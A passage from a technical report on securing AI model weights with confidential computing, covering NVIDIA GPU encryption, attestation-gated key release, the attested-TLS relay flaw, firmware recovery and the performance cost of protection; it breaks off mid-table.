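Before any weights move, NVIDIA's driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GPU System Processor agree on a master secret. They use SPDM, an industry protocol that lets parts of a computer identify each other and set up encrypted sessions. Each side sends the other a public value and combines the one it receives with its own private value. Both get the same secret, but the host can't calculate it from the messages it carries. The host could still pretend to be a GPU, so the virtual machine also checks the GPU's identity and firmware by attestation.

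The driver and the GPU derive 44 separate keys from the master secret. Six protect commands, small transfers and error reports that pass through the GPU System Processor, and another six protect traffic to SEC2. The remaining 32 belong to the eight logical copy engines, which manage bulk transfers. Each engine has two keys for the operating system's drivers and two for applications, with one key in each pair for each direction.

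After the virtual machine decrypts the model file into its private memory, NVIDIA's software encrypts a block of weights with the copy engine's inbound key and adds an authentication tag. It puts the encrypted block and tag in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all read. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. It checks the tag, decrypts the block and writes the plaintext into the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. The GPU's arithmetic units then read the weights from this region without further decryption. Results return the same way, encrypted with the outbound key.

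*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) confirms this route and gives the cipher as AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. The tag reveals any change to the data. To stop a host from replaying an old message, both ends keep a counter that goes up with every message and feeds into the encryption. The receiver uses its own count and ignores any number in the message, so an old message fails the check. This gives the GPU connection the replay protection that main memory lacks. The protection needs much less overhead here because messages arrive in order and one counter per direction covers the whole channel, whereas a program can read any of 17 billion memory lines at any time.

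A counter eventually runs out, and the more data one key encrypts, the more material an eavesdropper can collect for an attack on it. NVIDIA's software can replace the keys during operation in some configurations, but its August 2025 release notes listed no such support for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, or for Hopper's multi-GPU mode (NVIDIA, 2025). In Hopper's multi-GPU mode, the only way to get new keys was to shut down the confidential virtual machine and launch it again. Operators using that mode would have had a reason to restart machines on a schedule even if they weren't worried about intruders.

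Gu and colleagues could not observe every step in how application data moves, because the part of CUDA (NVIDIA's system for running general programs on GPUs) that transfers the weights is closed-source. They intercepted its calls to an encryption library and saw it collect the keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. They inferred the rest of their account of CUDA, though NVIDIA's own description agrees with them on the main route the data takes.

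The GPU also needs protection against forged instructions. For memory-management tasks, the driver first sends SEC2 signed commands that set up 16 launch channels inside the protected region. Each channel alternates between decrypting a batch of commands into protected memory and running it. The host sees an encrypted batch go in and an encrypted signal come out when the work is done. Some of the bookkeeping around these commands stays in plaintext.

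### Closing the GPU's other doors

A program inside the GPU could leak the weights by copying them to unprotected memory. To prevent this, the GPU raises a fault if an arithmetic unit tries to reach memory outside the protected region after reading from it. Data leaves the region only through engines that encrypt it first.

The host can normally also see into a GPU through a window of registers, small storage cells that report the GPU's state and control its settings. In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of this window and blocks the host from reading the protected memory. To test this, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and read the H100's whole 16 MB window, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million fields returned a nonzero value, and 80.25% returned error codes. With it on, 99.78% read zero, so the host couldn't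 tell whether a register existed at those addresses. Another 0.19% returned errors, and the remaining 1,042 fields, or 0.02%, still showed values.

NVIDIA needs to leave some registers visible so that the host can manage the card, but it hasn't published what all 1,042 do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to. The number of registers doesn't show how serious the exposure is, because a temperature reading is probably harmless, while a single value that follows the workload's activity might not be. The scan only read the registers, so it didn't show which ones a host could change.

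Technicians can also reach a server through a separate management controller, which has its own network connection and lets them update firmware or diagnose faults even when the main processor is off. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode limit this controller to basic information about the card's health and switch off the hardware debugging port. The GPUs also disable their performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A developer mode turns the counters back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a careful model owner would not send it any weights.

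The GPU also erases data after use. When a program frees memory, the driver sends signed commands to SEC2 to overwrite that memory with zeros. After a reset, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the rest of the server can access that memory again. Turning confidential mode on or off takes effect only after a reset, so the host can't switch off the protection while a model is running without erasing the model from GPU memory.

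### From Hopper to Rubin

The H100 that Gu and colleagues tested has 80 GB of memory. The 500 GB model from the earlier example needs at least seven such GPUs for its weights alone, so protecting a single GPU isn't enough for a model this large. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and these results can reveal information about the model and the prompts.

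Hopper offers a multi-GPU mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not the traffic between GPUs, which travels over NVLink. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted for speed. Someone who can tap the NVLink connections inside the server can read that traffic.

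Blackwell added encryption hardware to NVLink. Software support came later, and the August 2025 release still limited a confidential virtual machine to one Blackwell GPU. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported that systems with eight B200 GPUs and full NVLink encryption worked with driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* now lists support for up to eight GPUs, for both the B200 and the newer B300.

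Accounts differ on whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory, probably because NVIDIA sells two kinds of Blackwell server GPU. The RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips on its circuit board, connected by wires that someone could tap, and NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes state that the GPU encrypts its traffic with these chips. The B200, like the H100, has high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor. The H100 leaves this memory unencrypted because ordinary tapping tools can't reach it. The release notes don't mention memory encryption for the B200, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption for its PCIe and NVLink connections but not for its memory. NVIDIA doesn't state outright that the B200's memory is unencrypted, but its documents give no reason to assume otherwise, so a model owner should treat the weights there as plaintext.

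Rubin, the third generation, extends the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the connections between them. The processors are NVIDIA's own Vera chips, which have confidential computing built in, so the rack doesn't depend on TDX or SEV-SNP. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection. NVIDIA says Rubin protects GPU memory, but doesn't specify whether Rubin encrypts that memory or, like Hopper, blocks access to it.

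| GPU | Most GPUs in one protected system | Traffic between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 and H200 | 8 | Unencrypted | In the package, unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | 8 | Encrypted | In the package, no encryption documented |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 1 | None | Separate chips, encrypted |
| Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | In the package, protected by an unspecified method |

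AMD's GPUs are harder to assess. VentureBeat contrasts Rubin with AMD's competing Helios rack, which it says prioritizes open connection standards. AMD's processors do work with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, and did so in Gu and colleagues' tests.

A newer set of standards would remove the bounce buffer. The virtual machine checks the GPU and then lets it read private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe connection. Intel and AMD have each designed processor support for this, and Blackwell GPUs can use it. It avoids the extra copying, and Gu and colleagues say it would also reduce the risk of programmers overlooking data that needs encrypting, but the virtual machine has to trust the GPU with its memory. Software has also delayed the change. Gu and colleagues report that driver 590 still used only bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained its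 first support for the necessary authentication and link encryption in February 2026.

### What the vendors don't promise

Nertney and Mandakolathur name two kinds of attack that NVIDIA's GPUs are not meant to withstand, the first of which is denial of service. The host supplies the power, the network and the processor time and can withhold any of them, so a hostile administrator can shut down the doctor's chat assistant at any time. But the keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down and the GPU resets.

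The second is sophisticated physical attack. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the GPU's package to probe the memory inside, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA promises protection against basic physical attacks, including attacks that use interposers, small circuit boards inserted into a connection to watch or alter its traffic. It promises less for its reference design, which doesn't cover physical attacks at all.

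NVIDIA also lists replay of old data among the attacks it covers. Its own counters guard against replay on the connection to the GPU. For the server's main memory, NVIDIA relies on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and neither can detect an old line of memory written back to the same address. The weights pass through that memory on their way to the GPU, as do the keys that protect them.

Everything inside the protected boundary has to work correctly, including a lot of code. This trusted computing base includes the processor, Intel's or AMD's firmware, the virtual machine's operating system, NVIDIA's drivers and the GPU's firmware, much of which outsiders can't inspect. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because that machine holds the session keys and fully controls the GPU. An intruder who gets in through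 a bug in the inference program is already inside the boundary.

The boundary's position also depends on how the customer deploys the system. NVIDIA now offers a bare-metal option for AI laboratories that rent whole servers. It keeps out the company that owns the hardware, but the laboratory must still trust its own host software and administrators. Confidential virtual machines protect the workload from the host's software, but an administrator may still have a legitimate way in. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine, with full rights over the machine's contents. Memory encryption doesn't protect the data from that session, because the processor decrypts data for any program running inside the machine. The paper proposes giving the decryption keys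 only to a particular application after checking it, and disabling the functions in the virtual machine's kernel that could dump that application's memory.

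## How attestation decides who gets the decryption key

Memory encryption helps a model owner only if the server has it switched on and runs the right program. The owner can't inspect a distant server, so it usually ships the weights encrypted and withholds the key until the server's hardware has signed an attestation. Suppose an AI laboratory licenses its 500 GB model to a hospital, which runs it in its own data centre on an AMD server with an NVIDIA GPU.

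### Measuring the software

The laboratory supplies a virtual machine image containing firmware, a Linux kernel and the inference program. When the hospital's host loads the image, AMD's security processor hashes the initial contents before any of them run. A cryptographic hash turns data of any size into a short, fixed-length number, and changing one bit of the data gives an unrelated number. The hash of loaded software is called its measurement.

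Software that loads later needs measuring too. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the result to a running record:

new record = H(old record ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. To remove its own entry afterwards, a malicious component would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen value, which is infeasible. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe such records for the firmware, bootloader, kernel and initial file system in Cocos AI, the confidential computing platform they work on.

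Kubernetes chooses containers after the machine has started, so the machine's launch measurement doesn't cover them. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two pods running different containers on the same confidential machine would present the same launch measurement. A key service that checked only that measurement would let either pod collect the other's secrets. Confidential AI, which sells a confidential version of Kubernetes, therefore gives each workload its own identity, which covers the container's image and startup arguments.

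### Two chips, two signatures

The laboratory's key service sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The virtual machine creates a new public and private key pair and hashes the public key together with the nonce. It passes the hash to the processor, which puts it in the attestation report's field for data supplied by the virtual machine. The processor then signs the whole report, including the measurement, the firmware version and the security settings.

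The nonce stops the host from replaying an earlier report. The public key lets the key service encrypt its reply so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

On AMD servers, the security processor signs the report. On Intel servers, a small Intel program called the quoting enclave signs it, and the signed result is called a quote.

The GPU signs its own report with a key from a hierarchy built on the chip's unique identity key. NVIDIA burns that identity key into each chip during manufacture, and Gu and colleagues found evidence that only the GPU's Secure Processor can use it.

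Two valid reports don't prove that the processor and the GPU are in the same server. That assurance has to come from the measured software in the virtual machine, which sets up the encrypted session with the GPU and requests its report. If the hospital replaced the driver with one that accepted a report from a different GPU, the virtual machine's measurement would change.

### Checking the evidence

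A program called the verifier now checks both reports, starting with the signatures. One AMD certificate authenticates the key in this particular processor, and a second authenticates the key that signed the first certificate. The chain ends at AMD's root key, which the verifier already has. The verifier also checks a revocation list in case AMD has withdrawn any of these certificates.

Next, the verifier compares the reports with reference values, which are the measurements and settings it expects. The laboratory can calculate the values for its own image because it built the image. For the GPU's firmware, it depends on NVIDIA, which publishes known-good measurements in a file called a reference integrity manifest. In Cocos AI's system, the policy can also specify a minimum firmware version and the chip's identity.

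It matters who runs the verifier, because the hospital could make its own verifier approve anything. Cocos AI's client software does the checking itself, while NVIDIA offers a remote service that checks the GPU's report together with the processor's.

If a hospital engineer changes one line of the kernel so that it copies decrypted weights to a disk, the server is still genuine and its signatures are still valid, but the check on the kernel's measurement fails because it no longer matches the expected value.

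| Check | Laboratory's image | Image with the altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures lead back to AMD and NVIDIA | Pass | Pass |
| No certificate has been revoked | Pass | Pass |
| Report contains the right nonce | Pass | Pass |
| Firmware is recent enough | Pass | Pass |
| Software measurement matches the reference value | Pass | Fail |
| Key service's response | Sends the key | Sends nothing |

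The altered virtual machine can keep running, but it has only 500 GB of ciphertext. In Confidential AI's system, even the right image gets no key if its start-up arguments are different, so the engineer can't bypass the check by switching on a debugging option.

A legitimate update also changes the measurement. The laboratory has to add the new value to its policy before the hospital installs a security patch, or the patched service won't get its key. If the laboratory leaves the old value in the policy, the hospital can keep running the unpatched version.

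### Releasing the key

When every check passes, the key service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the public key from the report and sends it to the virtual machine. The virtual machine can then decrypt the weights and load them into the GPU.

On an ordinary Kubernetes cluster, a pod gets its secrets by presenting an identity that the control plane issued. Anyone who controls the control plane can give that identity to a malicious pod. Confidential AI treats the control plane as hostile and releases secrets based on the pod's measured code, not its identity. A thief with the hospital's administrator password can start any number of pods, but a pod receives the key only if it runs the approved program.

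The people who write the release policy still have to be trustworthy. A thief who can edit the policy can add the measurement of a malicious image, much like the thief in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's Amazon example. Confidential AI runs its key service in a confidential virtual machine, which protects the service's memory but not its administrators' passwords.

### What a pass proves

Passing attestation proves that genuine hardware, with acceptable firmware and settings, loaded software with the expected measurements, but not that the software is safe. GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes a flaw in Contrast, a confidential computing product from Edgeless Systems. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the Linux kernel runs. A hostile host could write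 one that took control of the virtual machine from inside, even though the kernel was the one the customer expected.

A program can also pass attestation when the people who wrote it are dishonest. If the laboratory's inference program secretly sends patients' notes back to the laboratory, its measurement will still match the reference value, because the laboratory calculated that value from the same program.

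Passing attestation also doesn't show where the machine is. AMD's report can identify the chip, but the same chip would produce an equally valid report in a locked data centre or in a burglar's garage, where the burglar would have time to attack the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding proof of which organisation a machine belongs to. That would help a laboratory that trusts a particular cloud company's buildings, though the laboratory would still have to trust the company's technicians.

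### Why outsiders need published builds

The laboratory knows which program its measurement identifies, but the hospital sees only a long number, which could belong to a program that protects the notes or to one that leaks them. To interpret the number, the hospital needs the source code and a way to confirm that this code produces this measurement.

Ordinary software builds make this difficult, because compilers often add the date, file paths or other details that differ between builds. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The hospital could then build the image itself, calculate the measurement and compare it with the one in the report. The laboratory would have to publish its serving software but could keep the weights secret.

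Another approach is to publish every finished build in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. The blog Unmitigated Risk reports that Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from its devices. A user's device communicates only with servers whose measurements appear in the log. Apple could still publish a harmful build, but researchers would have a copy to examine. Examining it takes longer without the source code, and either method helps only if someone competent checks the builds.

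Published builds cover only part of the trusted computing base. The GPU's firmware is closed, so outsiders can check only that it is the version NVIDIA approved.

### How an attacker can relay a valid attestation

The doctor's browser, or the laboratory's key service, must also verify that its encrypted connection ends inside the machine that produced the attestation. One common design, attested TLS, sends the attestation during connection setup, usually with the server's certificate. In 2026, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that such designs can fail.

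*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) outlines the simplest attack, which works when the attestation contains only the client's nonce. An attacker intercepts the connection and forwards the nonce to a genuine confidential machine. That machine returns a valid attestation, which the attacker passes to the client over a separate connection. The attestation passes the client's checks, so the client encrypts its data to the attacker. If the client is a key service, the attacker gets the key that decrypts the weights.

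Including the server's public key makes the attack harder, because the attacker must also steal the matching private key from a confidential machine. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the official US record of the flaw, lists physical access, side channels and attacks on the processor's speculative execution as ways to do this. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) adds bad random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, and software that relied on them might generate keys an attacker could guess.

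The team tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. Four each used a single value: the nonce that TLS already contains, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, or an "early exporter", which both sides calculate from the client's first message. The other three combined these values. The team modelled each design in ProVerif, a program that searches for sequences of messages that let an attacker break a protocol, and found that all seven were vulnerable to relays.

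They graded the designs by how closely the evidence matched the secrets used in the connection. TLS first produces a shared secret, then derives keys for the rest of the setup, and finally derives the keys that encrypt the user's data. In the version dated 5 September, Sardar and colleagues give these results:

| What the attestation includes | Tied to the shared secret | Tied to the setup keys | Tied to the data keys |
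|---|---|---|---|
| A nonce, the server's public key, or an attestation nonce with the public key | No | No | No |
| The early exporter, alone or in a combination | Yes | No | No |
| The team's proposed fix | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column is hard to achieve because the data keys depend on all the server's setup messages, including the one that carries the attestation. The attestation would therefore have to contain a value that can't exist until the attestation is finished. Sending the attestation after the setup avoids this problem, and Sardar and colleagues recommend that developers switch to this method urgently.

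### Affected systems and fixes

According to NIST's record, the flaw publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-33697 affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel servers, and no patch was available when the entry appeared in March 2026. Sardar and colleagues also found the flaw in Contrast, in Meta's Private Processing, in software libraries from Privasys and in a trial implementation adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group.

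Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* says version 0.9.0 mitigates the flaw by exchanging evidence over an established TLS connection, although in August the company published two more advisories rated critical. The Consortium's group responded by archiving its trial code in July, and Privasys by moving in September to attestation after setup. Sardar and colleagues say in a September draft that Contrast and Meta's system remain vulnerable. The paper behind the draft has been peer-reviewed for ESORICS 2026, a European security conference.

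Developers disagree about how serious the flaw is. Its severity score is 7.5 out of 10, higher than the scores of several attacks on the processors themselves, and Sardar and colleagues cite this comparison when they call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is partly misleading because, where the evidence includes the server's public key, the attacker needs a stolen private key and may have to attack the processor to get it. But the key can be stolen from any genuine machine that runs the approved software, so one badly protected server can endanger users who meant to connect to another.

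In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) still propose sending evidence during setup. Their version hashes the first messages from both sides together with the server's public key, which they say prevents relays. Sardar and colleagues reply that the hash contains no shared secret. The two groups disagree largely about whether to assume, as the proposal does, that the server's private key stays inside the protected machine. Sheffer and colleagues concede that their design still needs formal validation. They also recommend using an ordinary certificate alongside attestation, so that an attacker would have to impersonate a particular organisation as well as an approved machine.

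Van Lare (2026), who works for the confidential computing vendor Anjuna, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the hardware is sound and that the fault lies in one way of using it. Van Lare recommends attesting each machine, giving it a secret if it passes, and building the connection from that secret. An ordinary impostor would never receive the secret. But an attacker who can extract private keys from a protected machine could probably extract this secret too, so the method protects less against that attacker than Van Lare suggests.

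Two other proposals try to tie the evidence to a specific connection or machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) puts a hash of the server's temporary key-exchange value in the report. To relay that evidence, an attacker would need the secret behind the value, and anyone with that secret could already read the connection. *PRA-TLS* (2026) has two protected programs derive an encryption key that depends on the machine they run on. If an attacker sends the request to a different machine, the keys don't match and decryption fails.

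### Recovering from a firmware flaw

Sooner or later someone finds a flaw in the firmware that produces the reports. A patch alone isn't enough, because the hospital could keep or reinstall the old firmware and exploit the flaw to continue collecting keys. The laboratory needs a way to tell patched machines from unpatched ones, even if the unpatched firmware reports a false version.

AMD changes the attestation key whenever the trusted firmware changes. Sardar and colleagues note that the firmware derives the key from the firmware version number and secrets unique to the chip. After an update, the same processor signs with a new key, and AMD's certificate for that key confirms the firmware version. This works only if the old firmware cannot calculate the new key.

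Recovery begins when AMD releases the patch and the hospital installs it and restarts the server. The processor then derives its new attestation key, and the verifier obtains the matching certificate. Finally, the laboratory raises the minimum version in its policy, so its key service rejects reports from older firmware. If the laboratory forgets this last step, a hospital that wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old firmware.

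New attestation keys aren't always enough. If the flaw exposed the key that decrypts the weights, the laboratory has to re-encrypt the weights with a new key, and a thief who already has a decrypted copy can still use it. If an attacker has extracted the chip's underlying secrets, they can calculate its future attestation keys too, so the laboratory should stop trusting that chip.

This recovery process is a form of credential rotation. It replaces the key that a machine uses to prove its identity and makes the old one useless, much as changing a password does. It happens when someone discovers a flaw, not on a fixed schedule like Smith's.

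Regular restarts can also make the new policy take effect sooner. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so a machine that passed before the laboratory raised the minimum version can keep running with the key it already has. If the operator replaces the whole confidential virtual machine every hour, its replacement has to pass the new policy within an hour of the change. Replacing just the pods inside it has the same effect only if each new pod needs a fresh attestation to get its key.

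## What each defence costs to run

GPU time is usually the most expensive part of serving a large model, and both defences use some of it. Confidential computing slows the service slightly all the time. Rotation doesn't slow it, but ties up GPUs whenever a new pod is starting. An operator who combines them loses GPU time in both ways, and each restart takes longer because the weights have to pass through an encrypted connection.

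### The same server with protection on and off

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice with the same disks, model files and GPUs, changing only whether the virtual machine used TDX and the GPUs ran in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential inference and benefits if the measured overhead is low, but they also publish the settings that performed badly.

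The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights and uses about 6 billion of them for each token. The server handled 32 requests at a time, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. With protection on, eight GPUs produced about 3% fewer tokens per second (2.8% in one session and 3.6% in another). With four GPUs, the drop was 1.5%, and four were nearly as fast as eight for this model.

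Performance fell more with short answers, dropping 14% on the eight GPUs when each answer was 256 tokens long. Training performance fell 10–13%, and in one test with 8-bit numbers each training step took 24% longer.

A single GPU lost much more, 34–39% of its throughput, when it ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on an unmodified copy of the serving program SGLang. With patches, a single GPU lost less than 1%, but that test used a model with 72 billion weights, and fixed delays take up a smaller share of the running time in a bigger model. In a better comparison elsewhere in the paper, the patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed. The patches therefore probably account for most of the improvement.

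Protection did not increase power use, and it reserved only 700 MB of each GPU's 183 GB of memory.

### Two causes of the slowdown

The GPU does arithmetic at almost the same speed in either mode. Asad and Grunseid trace the lost time to communication, first between the processor and the GPU, then between GPUs.

The processor starts each piece of work on the GPU by sending it a command. In confidential mode, these commands travel over an encrypted channel. In a small test program, sending a command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 microseconds with it.

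The delay on each command adds up because the model produces text in steps. Each step generates one token for every request in the current batch and can need hundreds of commands. A serving program can avoid most of the delay by recording the commands as a "CUDA graph" and replaying them with a single command. Protection made a simulated step of 181 commands take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands one by one, but only 4% longer when it replayed a graph.

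Real serving programs fall between these extremes. vLLM, another widely used one, breaks its graph at every attention layer and still sends about 185 commands per step. The expected delay is:

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms per step

Asad and Grunseid compared this with a real run. With eight requests in the batch, vLLM produced 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it. At eight tokens per step, protection added 2.28 ms to each step, raising it from 4.51 ms to 6.79 ms.

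The match is close, but the paper doesn't explain how its authors counted the 185 commands. If they derived that number from the delay, the agreement proves little. The same calculation underestimates the delay in their simulated step, where 181 separate commands added 3.7 ms, or about 20 microseconds each. With all eight GPUs in confidential mode, the extra delay per command rose to about 31 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid therefore treat 12 microseconds per command as a minimum.

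This overhead is a fixed amount of time per step, so it is a smaller share of longer steps. It made each step 50% longer in the vLLM run, and is expected to add about 15% with the larger batches of a busy service.

SGLang's large loss has a related cause. Normally the program copies one step's tokens back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode the copy holds up the scheduler, so the GPU has to wait. In the test, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%. The patch moves the copying to a separate worker. In June 2026 this fix wasn't yet standard in the main serving programs, so an operator who installed one and switched on protection could have seen a loss that large.

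The second cause is encryption on NVLink, the connection between GPUs. Tensor parallelism, a common way to spread a model over several GPUs, splits each layer's matrices between them, so the GPUs have to combine their partial results at every layer. Encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11–18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The paper gives a speed loss of about 10% for the operations that combine results, although one pair of speeds it lists, 185 and 156 GB per second, is a 16% loss.

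Larger batches don't dilute this overhead, because they send more data and the overhead per byte stays the same. The overhead depends on the share of time the GPUs spend exchanging data. They exchange the most while processing the prompt, because they handle all its tokens together. A long answer spreads that overhead over more output, so the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and very small for answers of 2,048 tokens. Training involves heavy data exchange throughout.

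An operator can reduce the traffic by splitting the model differently. In tests with prompts of about 32,000 tokens, MiniMax lost 14.5% on four GPUs with tensor parallelism. Asad and Grunseid split a larger Qwen model across eight GPUs without dividing its attention layers, and it lost 1.9%.

### Why other benchmarks disagree

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a much larger loss than Asad and Grunseid's 3%. They rented a machine with one H100 from Google Cloud and reported throughput gaps of 17.7% for a 7-billion-weight model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-weight model. Chrapek and colleagues had earlier measured a loss of 4–8% on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure.

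The figures disagree partly because Wang and colleagues divide the gap between protected and unprotected speed by the protected speed, whereas Asad and Grunseid divide it by the unprotected speed. Calculated the second way, Wang and colleagues' losses are 15.0% and 17.5%, rather than 17.7% and 21.1%. Their original figures are useful for planning because they equal the extra capacity a service has to buy to keep its old output.

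Schambach and colleagues report an even larger "overhead" of 35–63% on an H200. They probably also divide the loss in speed by the protected speed, and the table converts their figures on that assumption. A service that lost 63% of its throughput would take almost three times as long per token, but the delay between tokens rose by at most 74%.

| Test | GPUs and model size | Reported gap | Share of unprotected throughput lost |
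|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned | 8 B200s, 229 billion weights | 2.8–3.6% | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid, unpatched | 1 B200, 8 billion | 34–39% | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300s, 397 billion | 1.0–7.5% | 1.0–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100, 7 billion | 4–8% | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100, 7 and 30 billion | 17.7% and 21.1% | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200, 8 billion | 35–63% | About 26–39% |

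NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but the average loss across the 14 settings in its table is nearly 4%.

Step length explains some of what remains. Schambach and colleagues ran a small model with 8-bit weights on a GPU with fast memory. Each of these shortens the step, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of it. The loss in their tests was greatest with one request at a time and smallest with 64.

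Software probably explains more, since NVIDIA's test included patches for confidential mode. Wang and colleagues don't name their serving program or measure where the time went, so it is unclear how much of their loss a patch would recover. Chrapek and colleagues' GPU test also used AMD processors, while the other tests on Hopper GPUs used Intel. Both teams that rented machines compared two separate rentals, whereas Asad and Grunseid changed the mode on one physical server.

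A test at light load can also understate the loss. When Wang and colleagues tested their larger model, protected throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests, while unprotected throughput kept improving until about 40. They advise planning for 15–25% more capacity on a similar single-GPU service and then testing with real traffic. Asad and Grunseid's results support a much smaller allowance for a tuned Blackwell server.

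Asad and Grunseid's comparison leaves out the overhead of virtualisation, because both of their runs used a virtual machine. An operator who now runs containers directly on the server would incur that overhead as well. Chrapek and colleagues measured it at 2–5% for a model running only on Intel processors.

### Prices and availability

If the hourly rent stays the same, losing 3% of throughput raises the cost of each token by 3.1%. Losing 39% raises it by 64%, because the operator pays the same rent for 61% of the output.

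An operator can run small models without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on Intel CPUs, where TDX and SGX reduced throughput by about 5–11% compared with a server that had neither protection nor virtualisation. The loss under TDX grew to 12–24% when the work was split across two CPUs, partly because the software didn't keep data in the memory nearest the CPU using it.

They then calculated the cost per million tokens from Google's discounted "spot" prices. For the 7-billion-weight model, a confidential H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a processor-only TDX machine when handling one request at a time. With 128 requests at once, the two cost about the same. Longer prompts also favoured the GPU. The TDX machine therefore suits a clinic with occasional short requests better than a busy chat service.

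Hardware prices in the same 2025 paper were about $30,000 for the H100 and between $2,130 and $10,710 for each Intel processor. Confidential and ordinary GPU servers both need the two kinds of chip, so the extra hardware cost falls mainly on operators whose existing chips lack a confidential mode. NVIDIA's older A100 lacks one, for example, while rotation works on any GPU that Kubernetes can assign to a pod.

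Rental options have also been limited. According to Chrapek and colleagues, only Azure and Google offered confidential H100s for production use in 2025, and no cloud company offered Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Wang and colleagues reported in 2026 that Google's H100 option requires a particular machine type with a single GPU. One GPU can hold their 30-billion-weight model but not a 500 GB one.

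Confidential mode also slows models that need several servers, because network cards can no longer read GPU memory directly. Chrapek and colleagues report that data passing between confidential H100 machines has to go through the CPUs, which limits it to 3 GB per second instead of 40. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, so their 3% figure doesn't apply to models that run on several.

### Losing the profiling tools

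Engineers tune GPU software with profilers, which record how long each operation takes. Confidential mode restricts profilers and the GPU's performance counters. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler still ran but could no longer trace work inside the GPU. The timers that programs use to measure GPU operations sometimes returned negative durations.

Broken timers can slow the service as well as inconvenience its engineers. Serving programs time several versions of an operation at start-up and keep the fastest, so with wrong timings they may choose a slow one. NVIDIA's patches switch to a different clock on the GPU.

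Engineers can still profile the software on the processor and measure total throughput. For more detailed measurements, they need a second system without protection, or a GPU in developer mode, which fails attestation. Either way, they have to use test data instead of real users' prompts. A fault that appears only in protected production is hard to track down this way.

### What rotation costs

Sheriff and colleagues' only comment on the cost of rotation is that the constant replacement of pods "needs careful management". Start-up times from other research give a rough idea of that cost. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for about 70 billion and 300 seconds for more than 400 billion.

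A starting pod occupies its GPUs before it can serve requests. If it takes s seconds to start and runs for T seconds, rotation uses s/T of the GPU time. The table applies this formula to those times and to R6 Security's figure of 15 seconds with a warm standby.

| Start-up time | GPU time lost, hourly rotation | GPU time lost, rotation every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
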